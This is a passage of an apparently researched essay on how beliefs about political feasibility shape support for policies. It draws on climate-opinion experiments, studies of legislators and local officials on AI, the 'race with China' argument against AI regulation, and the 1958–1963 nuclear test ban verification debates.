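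Other evidence on polls is mixed. A post on the LSE EUROPP Blog reports an experiment in which people who saw poll results held much the same opinions as people who did not, although those who changed their estimate of what others thought about vaccination also tended to change their own view. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) found further signs that reporting a majority opinion strengthens it, but only under certain conditions. Even where polls change opinions, beliefs about feasibility may not be the reason. Rothschild and Malhotra point out that people may want to be on the winning side, or may assume that a majority knows something they don't.

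### Two weeks in Germany

In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (2026), Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues asked about feasibility and support separately. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,801 Germans shortly before the September 2021 federal election and reached 2,019 of them again afterwards. In the first survey, a random half saw an infographic of real poll results, including that 73% of Germans favored taxing aviation fuel and that 84% thought the government was doing too little to protect the climate.

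Respondents then rated how likely parliament was to adopt various measures, from very unlikely to very likely. They were told to ignore whether they supported the measures. They also gave their own opinions of them. The table shows how much the infographic changed the average answers.

| Measure | Estimate of public support, two weeks later | Perceived chance of adoption, same day (5-point scale) | Own support, same day (scale points) |
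|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic climate action | +3.2 percentage points | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Tax on air travel or its fuel | +2.3 | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Carbon tax on goods and services | +2.8 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Ban on new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 | +2.3 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

There were no statistically significant changes in people's own support or in their intentions to fly less, use public transport or switch to renewable electricity. The largest change in perceived feasibility was 0.15, equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step on the scale. By the second survey, all the effects on perceived feasibility had disappeared, but people's revised estimates of public opinion had lasted.

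The effect may have faded because Germans learned more about what parliament would do from the election than they could from an infographic. Barnfield and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, since the effect faded about as much among people who knew the result well as among those who did not. People may also have remembered that the public was favorable but stopped connecting this with what politicians would do.

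The experiment was not a very strong test, because most Germans had little to learn. Before seeing the infographic, the median respondent guessed that 47% of the public supported a carbon tax and 33% supported the car ban, while the same survey found actual support of 41% and 28%. The third of respondents who had guessed lowest learned the most, and their estimates of support for a carbon tax were still 8 points higher two weeks later. But their own support for the tax had not risen significantly, even on the day they saw the infographic.

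A simple correlation from the same survey would have been misleading. The third of respondents with the highest guesses of public support for a carbon tax rated it 1.2 scale points more favorably than the third with the lowest guesses, even after the researchers controlled for environmental concern and feelings about the Green Party. Much of this gap probably exists because people assume that others agree with them, as Bartels found with primary voters in 1980. Comparing the gap with the experiment's result is somewhat unfair to the experiment, though, because the two groups' guesses were still more than 30 points apart in the second survey, while the infographic moved the average guess by only 3.

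### Fewer strong opponents of a carbon tax

Average support for a policy can stay the same while the number of strong opponents changes, and for a controversial policy those opponents may matter more than the average. Fang and Innocenti (2024) therefore measured strong opposition as well as support in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*. In August 2022, they asked 2,688 American adults about a carbon tax that would return its revenue to the public in equal payments.

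All participants watched a short video introducing climate change. One group also watched a video reporting that 69% of Americans wanted the country to take steps to become carbon neutral by 2050. Participants had estimated 57.5% on average. A second group watched an explanation of how a carbon tax works, a third watched both videos, and a control group watched only the introduction.

In the control group, 64% supported the tax. The message about public opinion and the explanation each increased support by about 4 percentage points, and the two together increased it by 6. Four to six months later, the researchers surveyed about 2,170 of the same people under a different study name, and the difference between the groups had disappeared. The treated groups had mostly kept their new opinions, but support in the control group had risen to match. The videos seem to have won earlier support from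 people who would soon have supported the tax anyway.

The pattern for strong opposition was different. Immediately after the videos, strong opposition was 4 points lower among people who had seen both messages than in the control group (19%). At the follow-up it was 5 points lower than in the control group (22%), so the combined message had reduced the number of strong opponents by about a quarter. Most of the reduction was among independents and Republicans. Neither message alone significantly affected strong opposition.

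People did not need to remember the 69% figure for this to happen. By the follow-up, their estimates of public support were no different from the control group's. Fang and Innocenti suggest that the figure made people more willing to listen to the explanation. Participants who had just heard the figure were about 5 points less likely to call the explanation politically biased. Months later, people who had seen both messages were also about 6 points more likely than the control group to think the tax would reduce emissions.

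Fang and Innocenti interpret the decline in strong opposition as a possible shift in the Overton window. That is plausible, since politicians often avoid policies that a minority strongly dislikes, but the experiment did not measure whether any politician became more willing to propose the tax. The message also described support for a goal rather than for the tax, so participants had no direct evidence that the tax could pass. The result still suggests that an insider who says nobody wants a policy may make people less willing to hear the case for it, even if few of its supporters change their minds, an effect that a measure of average support would miss.

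### When the chance of success should matter

A voter's beliefs about other voters could change her vote more than her opinions. Suppose a primary voter values a Warren presidency at 100, a Biden presidency at 80 and a Trump presidency at 0. If she thinks Warren has a 45% chance of beating Trump and Biden has a 60% chance, a Warren nomination is worth 45 to her and a Biden nomination is worth 48. She votes for Biden, although she prefers Warren. If she comes to think that Warren's chance is 50%, she switches. A voter who valued a Biden presidency at 50 would have backed Warren in both cases, so evidence about electability changes only the votes of people for whom the two nominations are worth nearly the same.

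Suppose a pollster asks the same woman whether she supports a carbon tax that she values at 10 more than having no tax. Its expected value to her is 0.5 if it has a 5% chance of adoption and 5 if it has a 50% chance, but both are above zero. She has no reason to say no, because she can support the tax without giving up anything, such as a vote for something else.

Some policies, such as climate treaties, work only if others cooperate. Barnfield and colleagues cite an experiment by Mildenberger and Tingley (2019), in which Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement with China after learning that 98% of Chinese people believed that global warming was happening. An agreement that China might ignore is worth less than one it will probably keep. Believing that others will not agree is therefore likely to reduce support for a treaty more than support for a domestic tax, because it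 is also a reason to think the treaty would not work.

In the experiment by Dill and colleagues, too, the odds of success affected choices between plans more than ratings of them. But the results of the American primary and the German survey may have differed for another reason. Corbett and colleagues changed voting intentions only when they described how elections turn out, not when they described what people think. The German infographic also described what people think, so it might have failed with candidates too, and a message about similar climate laws that had passed elsewhere might have worked in Germany. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that gave both kinds of message to people judging a policy and to people choosing between rival ones. The contrast can't be explained by one group's answers being more binding, because the primary voters only stated their intentions,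 which committed them to no more than stating an opinion would.

### Effort, donations and coalitions

If this reasoning is right, beliefs about feasibility should affect whether people campaign or donate, and which causes they campaign for, more than what they tell pollsters. Someone deciding whether to spend a weekend campaigning has to weigh the lost weekend against the difference their work might make. That difference is small if the cause is either hopeless or sure to win. People should therefore make the most effort when they expect a close result, and good news about public support could sometimes lead them to do less.

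Studies that measured donations have produced conflicting results. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues let Americans divide $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions, and carried out a random subset of the decisions. Some of the 6,000 participants first learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, and others that 79% think people should. The first message raised donations by $12 (about 5%) and the second by $16 (about 6%). Both also increased support for climate policies, and the effects were strongest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous.

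Fang and Innocenti let participants divide a possible $100 prize between themselves, a group that lobbies for a carbon tax and a wildlife charity. None of the videos increased donations to the lobbying group. Control participants gave it about $10 on average, and more than half gave it nothing. This is a closer test of political effort than the experiment by Andre and colleagues, because money for lobbying is wasted if the campaign fails, while a carbon offset does some good whatever other people do. The larger donations in their experiment may therefore reflect a wish to do one's share more than greater hope of success.

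At the follow-up, people who had seen the explanation of the carbon tax gave the lobbying group about $2.20 less than those who had not. Fang and Innocenti suggest that people may feel less pressure to support a cause when they expect less opposition. But donations were also lower among those who saw the explanation without the figure on public opinion, so complacency about what others thought is not a very convincing explanation.

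These messages were all encouraging, whereas an insider who calls a measure unrealistic discourages people. Barnfield and colleagues describe an American experiment by Bolsen, Leeper and Shapiro (2014) that tested both kinds of message. People falsely told that only a small minority believed humans cause climate change and would consider acting on it were less willing to act and less confident that action would help. Often, telling people that a majority would act had no effect. The generals' opposition likewise moved opinion more than their approval did. Experiments with encouraging messages may therefore underestimate the effect of an insider's discouragement, although Bolsen and colleagues measured willingness to act rather than what people later did.

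Unpaid effort is harder to measure in a survey, and none of these experiments tracked whether people volunteered, signed anything in public or joined a campaign. The experiments also didn't ask people to choose between a strong bill and a weaker one that experts call realistic. The primary voters' choice between Warren and Biden comes closest, and an advocacy group faces much the same choice when it decides which bill its members will work on that year.

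## What politicians do when told what voters and researchers think

When an advocacy group works on the weaker of two bills because it seems more realistic, the group is guessing what legislators will accept. Legislators, in turn, guess what voters will accept, and they are often wrong. Broockman and Skovron (2018) found that American state politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. A bill can therefore fail because legislators think their constituents would object to it, even when most of them support it.

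Congressional staff make similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who turn letters, polls and lobbying into advice for a member of Congress. The 101 people who answered (a response rate of 9.6%) estimated what share of their district or state supported each of five policies. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates based on large opinion surveys.

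Of the staff who answered, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Actual support for the carbon limits ranged from 50% to 82% across districts, while the guesses covered almost the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Accuracy did not vary with years of experience, or generally with whether the election was close. Like the primary voters of 1980, staff assumed that others agreed with them. The errors of staff who favored a policy and staff who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points, depending on the policy.

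Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups made larger errors. This is only a correlation, and the survey could not separate the influence of business from that of conservatism because its business groups were mostly conservative. But the survey also included an experiment in which staff imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staff thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each version went to only 17 to 36 people, so these percentages are rough. If the pattern is real, a company can make a policy look politically infeasible without arguing that it is, by getting its employees to write letters.

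### Invitations to a climate webinar

If politicians hold back because they underestimate public support, telling them the true level of support should make them more willing to act. *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, by Pereira, Giger and colleagues, tested this on working politicians who did not know they were in an experiment. Oxford Net Zero, a University of Oxford program, emailed 21,932 mayors, councillors and other local officials in the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and France, inviting them to an April 2021 webinar on how local governments could reach net zero emissions. The researchers randomly varied the invitations' wording. Recipients opened 5,298 of the emails, and the analysis compares the 1,651 local governments these officials belonged to.

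Pereira and colleagues tested three possible barriers by varying the invitations officials received. Officials might underestimate local support for climate policy, so some of the American and British invitations included estimates of local opinion on climate. They might expect the benefits to come too late to help them at the next election, so each invitation stressed either short-term benefits, such as an advantage in the recovery from the pandemic, or secure jobs in the coming decades. They might also distrust whoever was proposing the policy, so the sender was either a climate scientist or a local councillor. Both senders were real people from the same country, of the same gender and ethnicity and a similar age.

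The researchers recorded whether officials clicked any links in the invitation and how many they clicked. Five days after the webinar, every official received the same follow-up email with a link to Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign in which cities pledge to reach net zero. A click on that link is a weak measure of commitment, since an official might only have wanted to read about the campaign. The researchers had planned to count pledges but could not get the data.

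| What varied in the invitation | Officials | Change in share clicking any link |
|---|---|---|
| Local opinion figures instead of none | US | −3.7 points (not significant) |
| Long-term benefits instead of short-term | All six countries | −1.5 points (not significant) |
| Scientist as sender instead of councillor | Five European countries | +2.3 points (significant) |
| Scientist as sender instead of councillor | US | −4.2 points (not significant) |

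On average, the opinion figures did not make American officials more interested, and British officials did not respond to them either. This may be because politicians no longer underestimated support for climate policy as much as they once had. The researchers could not check this because they did not first ask officials to estimate that support.

The effect of the figures on American officials' interest varied with local support for regulating carbon dioxide, becoming about 10 percentage points more favorable for every five points of additional support. The estimates imply that the figures lowered interest where support was below about 74% and raised it where support was higher. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the figures made officials more responsive to their constituents, which may be right. But among officials who saw no figures, interest fell as local support rose, after adjusting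 for party vote and other local characteristics. The figures roughly cancelled that decline, so officials who saw them were about equally interested everywhere. It is not clear why officials in places with more support should have been less interested to begin with.

Long-term arguments led officials to click on slightly fewer links than short-term ones did, but the difference came almost entirely from the United States and was not quite statistically significant.

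In Europe, the scientist's invitations did better than the politician's, although the researchers had expected politicians to listen more to a fellow politician. The American result is uncertain, but in an exploratory analysis of officials elected on party ballots, Republicans were 14.7 percentage points less likely to click when the invitation came from the scientist. Dislike of foreign experts might be part of the explanation, since both senders were based in Britain. The simpler explanation is that climate science had become a partisan issue in the United States. Guisinger and Saunders found that experts have little influence on the public there once the parties are far apart.

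By the follow-up email, sent 19 days after the invitation, the choice of sender made no detectable difference to clicks on the pledge link. A single email from an unfamiliar organization is a weak treatment, so this result is weak evidence of what an adviser or a committee witness could achieve. The scientist also didn't claim that anything was possible or impossible. The experiment does show that experts can get slightly more of a politician's attention without getting any more commitment.

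### Brazilian mayors and their tax letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports stronger effects from two experiments at conferences of Brazilian local governments. In the first, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood program would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Each received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a study of such a program had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, which the researchers estimated were worth about $36.

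After seeing a result, officials gave roughly two-thirds of the weight to their earlier opinion and one-third to the study. Someone who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read of a gain of 0.1 would settle on about 0.3. About 28% did not change their estimate. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was too small. A study in Colombia had nearly 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, and under simple assumptions it should have counted 11 times as much relative to an official's earlier opinion, but it counted only 1.8 times as much. Politicians may likewise give an insider's confident verdict nearly the same credit whether a lot of evidence supports it or very little.

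Officials responded about equally to results that were better and worse than they had expected. The American public, by contrast, responded more to generals' opposition than to their support. But learning that a policy has a smaller benefit than expected is much milder news than hearing that it can't be done, so officials might not respond as evenly to that kind of verdict. Officials whom the studies had made more optimistic also offered more tickets for practical advice on running a program, which suggests that people's beliefs about whether a policy works affect how much effort they will put into it.

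In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention in late 2016 to a 45-minute session about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38% came. The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the probability of sending reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20 points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the effect was about 4 points.

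This looks like the informing route, because mayors who attended, and their tax officials, also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that the recommendation alone would have worked as well, in which case the mayors were deferring to the researchers or to the national confederation that hosted them. To test this, they would have needed a third group that heard the recommendation without the studies.

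The letters were also an especially easy policy to adopt, since they are cheap, nobody campaigns against them, and a Brazilian mayor can decide alone to send them. A legislator who becomes convinced that an AI bill would work still has to expect enough colleagues to support it, so evidence that changes beliefs about technical feasibility may not change votes.

### Local officials on AI

Many local politicians in the US feel they know too little to make decisions about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. When asked whether they felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

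They still had opinions, but these changed quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. The share who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023.

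Such rapid change suggests that many officials had not settled their views, and the narrowing gap between the parties left more room for experts to influence them. The climate experiment by Rinscheid and colleagues is a reason for caution, because endorsements had less effect on the policy people knew less about. Hatz and colleagues asked whether regulation was desirable, not whether it was feasible. The surveys are also more than three years old, and officials have heard a great deal about AI since.

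### The race with China

They and members of Congress have repeatedly heard the argument that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. This is a judgment about feasibility. People who make it accept that Congress could regulate AI, but think the attempt would be self-defeating because China would not stop developing it.

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors if their work on technologies such as facial recognition was restricted. In 2024 opponents of a California AI safety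 bill warned on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would let China take the lead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces the same argument through company filings and congressional hearings. In Senate testimony in July 2023, Amodei argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could weaken the country's competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Two months later, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" and said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At the hearing, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also spoke of winning against China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,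 asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

Companies were using this language years before the 2025 hearing, but that doesn't prove that Congress learned it from them. Both could have taken it from the Chinese government's plan or from defense officials, who were giving similar warnings by 2019. Industry and government sources also often overlapped. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a national commission on AI that warned Congress about China in 2021, and many of its members were industry insiders. Transformer also has ties to the subject. Its editor co-wrote the forthcoming paper on which the article draws, and its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

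The companies making the argument had a stake in the outcome and were not independent of one another, and they drew incompatible conclusions from it. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips so that China would fall behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said America would win by sharing its technology with the world. OpenAI's filing mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data. Because each company used the argument to support a policy it already wanted, a legislator can learn little from it about whether regulation would make America lose the race.

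It is also unclear how far China is racing. Abiri writes that Chinese leaders also treat AI as a contest between great powers, and notes that in 2023 the government dropped a plan to require licenses for all generative AI services before release. But the final rules still required security assessments and filings on algorithms. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy is about spreading the technology through the economy and does not mention human-level AI.

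The spread of the argument also doesn't show that it changed votes. In May 2025 the House passed a huge budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters of the moratorium said the country would lose to China without it, but members could have voted for the bill without supporting that provision, and the moratorium never became law. Members who already disliked regulation may have used the race with China as a respectable reason for opposing it.

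The argument could also be partly self-fulfilling in China. When the White House published an AI plan in the summer of 2025 that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. That is one person's remark, but if it is right, the two governments could each end up confirming the other's reason for not slowing down.

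## The nuclear test ban: scientists decide what can be verified, 1958 to 1963

Fear that a rival would keep testing in secret also shaped the first attempts to ban nuclear tests. Public pressure for a ban grew after 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The Soviet government wanted to stop testing first and agree on controls later. The American government wanted controls first, because it thought a closed society could cheat more easily than an open one. Both governments eventually sent scientists to determine whether instruments could detect a secret test.

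The Soviet and American governments expected different things from the scientists. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused technical talks because he considered a ban a political matter. President Eisenhower replied that such studies were "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the scientists would settle its details, while the Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was possible.

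The scientists had very little evidence. Before 1958 the United States had conducted only one fully contained underground test, Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the force of 1,700 tons of TNT). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested American nuclear weapons, announced that instruments had not detected it beyond 250 miles. After scientists protested, the AEC raised the figure to about 2,300 miles, relying on a record from Alaska in which the signal barely stood out from the background.

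### The experts agree on a network

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, called it in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The three American delegates were physicists. According to the historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher was a moderate supporter, and James Fisk, the chairman, was neutral. The Soviets also brought a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent only three junior observers.

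The experts readily agreed that instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. A deep underground test can be detected at a distance only by its seismic waves, but earthquakes produce them too. The only accepted way to tell a test from an earthquake was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations.

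This method needs many stations with clear records. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more but few of one kiloton. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the events of five kilotons or more that the posts couldn't identify, between 20 and 100 a year.

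The conference recommended a system based on Penney's and concluded that policing a ban was technically feasible. The experts could use seismology to estimate how many stations each threshold required, but not to decide whether five kilotons was low enough. They arrived at that figure by bargaining over the size of the network.

Eisenhower promptly offered to negotiate a treaty based on the report, and stressed that the Soviet experts had agreed with it. He also offered to stop testing for a year once talks began, which they did on October 31. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller, a leading promoter of nuclear weapons, complained that the experts had ignored deliberate cheating.

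### New data and five possible responses

Before the talks opened, all three nuclear powers hurried to finish large series of tests. The American series, Hardtack II, included seven underground explosions according to Barth, or eight according to Richards and Zavales. Their seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected based on Rainier, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about five-kiloton explosions was true only of explosions of about 20 kilotons.

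The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records officials' discussion of these results on December 30, 1958. A week earlier, the AEC had written that the network could probably detect far less than scientists had believed, and had proposed banning only atmospheric tests for the time being. Fisk told the meeting that the ability to detect explosions had hardly changed, and that the problem was identifying them.

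Eisenhower's science advisers thought that more instruments and stations could restore or even improve the network's original capability. They listed five options: ban only atmospheric tests, improve the network, use inspections more effectively, permit small underground tests, or have no ban. They wrote that a judgment of how far inspections would deter cheating "cannot be made on technical grounds alone".

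Congress heard a gloomier account from Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, who testified in early 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated what a network could detect. Seismologists had also found a much better way to identify explosions, which produce far weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes that otherwise look the same size. Researchers published strong evidence of this in 1963, too late for the negotiators to use.

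Soviet, American and British scientists met again in November and December 1959 to discuss the new data. The Americans fitted the line M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviets fitted M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y, where M is seismic magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton test would therefore have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as such a test, while the Soviets estimated 3,000.

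Later formulas quoted by Richards and Zavales give a one-kiloton test a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada, roughly halfway between the two estimates, and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site. The comparison is rough because the scientists also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use, but it suggests that the Americans underestimated the signals, especially those from the Soviet site, which they most wanted to monitor.

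Barth found that every scientist's technical position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed about whether a ban was desirable. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists were insincere, or that the US government had told American scientists to emphasize disagreement. The data were uncertain enough for both sides to find support for what they already thought. So a senator who heard several American seismologists agree learned little more than he could have from one.

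### A bomb in a large cavity

In 1959, the physicist Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published a theory of how to hide an underground test. In an ordinary test, the bomb is packed tightly into rock, and the blast melts and crushes the rock around it. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, most of its energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The walls flex and spring back instead of breaking, so the seismic waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken them by a factor of up to 300, enough to make a 300-kiloton bomb look like a one-kiloton one.

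Latter opposed a test ban, so listeners had reason to discount the theory. But Hans Bethe, one of the ban's most prominent supporters, defended the theory alongside Latter at the 1959 meeting. Because the theory hurt Bethe's own cause, his support was good evidence that the physics was sound, and it was. Some Soviet scientists argued that a cavity would make no difference or would even strengthen the signal.

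Although the theory was correct, a country could not necessarily use it to cheat. Lloyd Berkner's panel, which the White House appointed in 1959, expected a much smaller reduction than Latter did. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) discusses the only two nuclear tests that have provided good measurements, both of which took place later.

| Estimate or test | Yield | Factor by which a cavity weakens the signal |
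|---|---|---|
| Latter's theory, 1959 | – | up to 300 |
| Berkner panel, 1959 | – | about 10 |
| Romney's testimony to Congress, 1963 | – | 200 |
| American test in Mississippi, 1966 | 0.38 kilotons | about 70 |
| Soviet test in Kazakhstan, 1976 | 8–10 kilotons | 12 to 15 |

The Soviet cavity was 74 meters across but too small to muffle the explosion fully, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the blast. To muffle even five kilotons fully in salt, a country would need a cavity about that size roughly 900 meters underground. It would also have to dig the cavity in secret and keep radioactive gas from escaping. In 1962, American engineers planned a far smaller cavity, for a 0.1-kiloton explosion. The project was supposed to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity.

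### How many inspections are enough?

If instruments could not identify every event, inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious ones, and the negotiators increasingly argued about how many. In February 1960 the Americans proposed a treaty that would permit underground tests below magnitude 4.75. They thought that inspecting 30% of the unidentified events above that level, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union, would be enough to deter cheating. The next month the Soviets accepted the threshold, on condition that nobody carried out smaller tests either. They rejected the quota because they feared that inspectors would be spies.

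| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted in the USSR | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 20 | no quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The Soviet offer changed over time. Moscow refused any inspections for much of 1962, but Khrushchev dropped this refusal in a letter to President Kennedy that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Harvard Crimson took the American request for seven inspections as a tacit admission that a treaty needed very few.

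Better data had made the lower numbers possible. By August 1962 American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union. Under the 30% standard of 1960, that would have required three to five inspections, close to what the Soviets offered. But by then the Americans had dropped the threshold and were proposing to ban all underground tests, so smaller events mattered too. They also had new reason for caution. In December 1961 they had exploded a three-kiloton device about 350 meters underground in New Mexico, and seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometers, which would have marked it as an earthquake.

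An example shows how much the gap between three inspections and seven mattered. Suppose 12 earthquakes a year can't be distinguished from nuclear tests, inspectors choose which suspicious events to visit at random, and they always recognize a test site when they visit one. A single secret test would then be one of 13 suspicious events, and the chance of catching it would be 54% with seven inspections and 23% with three. If the Soviets needed five tests in a year to develop a new warhead, the chance of catching at least one would be 96% with seven inspections and 68% with three.

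A president should have rejected both numbers if he thought one hidden test could endanger the country, but could have settled for three if he thought that only a series of tests could do so and that Soviet leaders would not accept a two-in-three chance of exposure.

American advisers disagreed about how risky a test ban would be. In 1958 a panel under Bethe judged the risks small and the political advantages large. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, concluded that the Soviets could study most of the important principles of weapons design with tests too small for the proposed system to detect. Even complete agreement on the seismology would not have settled the matter. In March 1962, after American and British experts had agreed on a joint set of findings, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* warned that the British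 government might use them to argue that each country's own instruments were enough to monitor a ban. The U.S. government thought the same findings gave it no reason to drop its demand for international control.

Whether a test ban counted as verifiable therefore depended on how much cheating would matter, and the same would be true of a treaty to slow down AI. Seismologists were no better qualified than anyone else to make that political judgment.

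### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In July 1963 Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to seek a full ban, but to settle for a partial one if necessary. The negotiators gave up on a full ban within days. On July 25 they initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and contained no provisions for inspection. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

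The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* repeats the usual explanation that the treaty left out underground tests partly because experts were not sure they could detect them. There is a good case for this. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favored a full ban. They failed to agree on inspections, which nobody would have needed if instruments could have identified every event. If Romney had told Congress in 1959 that almost no earthquakes were ambiguous, the Americans would have had little reason to insist on inspections, and the Soviets would have had little to object to.

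But many of those who cited technical doubts had other reasons for opposing a full ban. The Defense Department and the AEC opposed one before Hardtack II produced any data. In 1960 a study sponsored by the Defense Department estimated that 21 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. It assumed that the United States would build large airfields there and hire icebreakers to bring in supplies, and officials discarded it within weeks. The strongest evidence is that in 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the limited treaty only on condition that the United States continue an extensive program of underground tests. A full ban would have prohibited those tests, however well seismologists could detect them.

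Khrushchev had his own reasons for accepting a limited ban. In a telegram quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Harriman attributed Khrushchev's interest in a treaty mainly to his quarrel with China, which he hoped to isolate. A limited ban was enough for that purpose. The National Security Archive (2003) concludes that pressure on both sides to keep testing also shaped the treaty.

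Both explanations are probably partly right. Technical doubt made a full ban much harder to achieve, because a treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate and opponents could use the doubt to persuade senators who had no interest in warhead design. A full ban would have failed if 15 of the 80 senators who voted for the limited treaty had opposed it. Without the doubt, opponents would have had to rely on the case for continued testing, but they might still have won over 15 senators.

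Because officials considered seismology inadequate, the Defense Department increased government funding for it more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, according to Barth. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. But without a full ban, nobody built the Geneva network, which Richards and Zavales estimate would have performed about ten times better than that standard. In this respect, the judgment that monitoring was too weak helped keep it weaker than it could have been. Meanwhile, testing moved underground, where six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades.

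### The comprehensive treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The US Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its aging warheads. *The politics of verification* had already examined how American and Soviet negotiators handled earlier talks, from 1982 to 1990, and concluded that people could misuse technical arguments to keep testing going.

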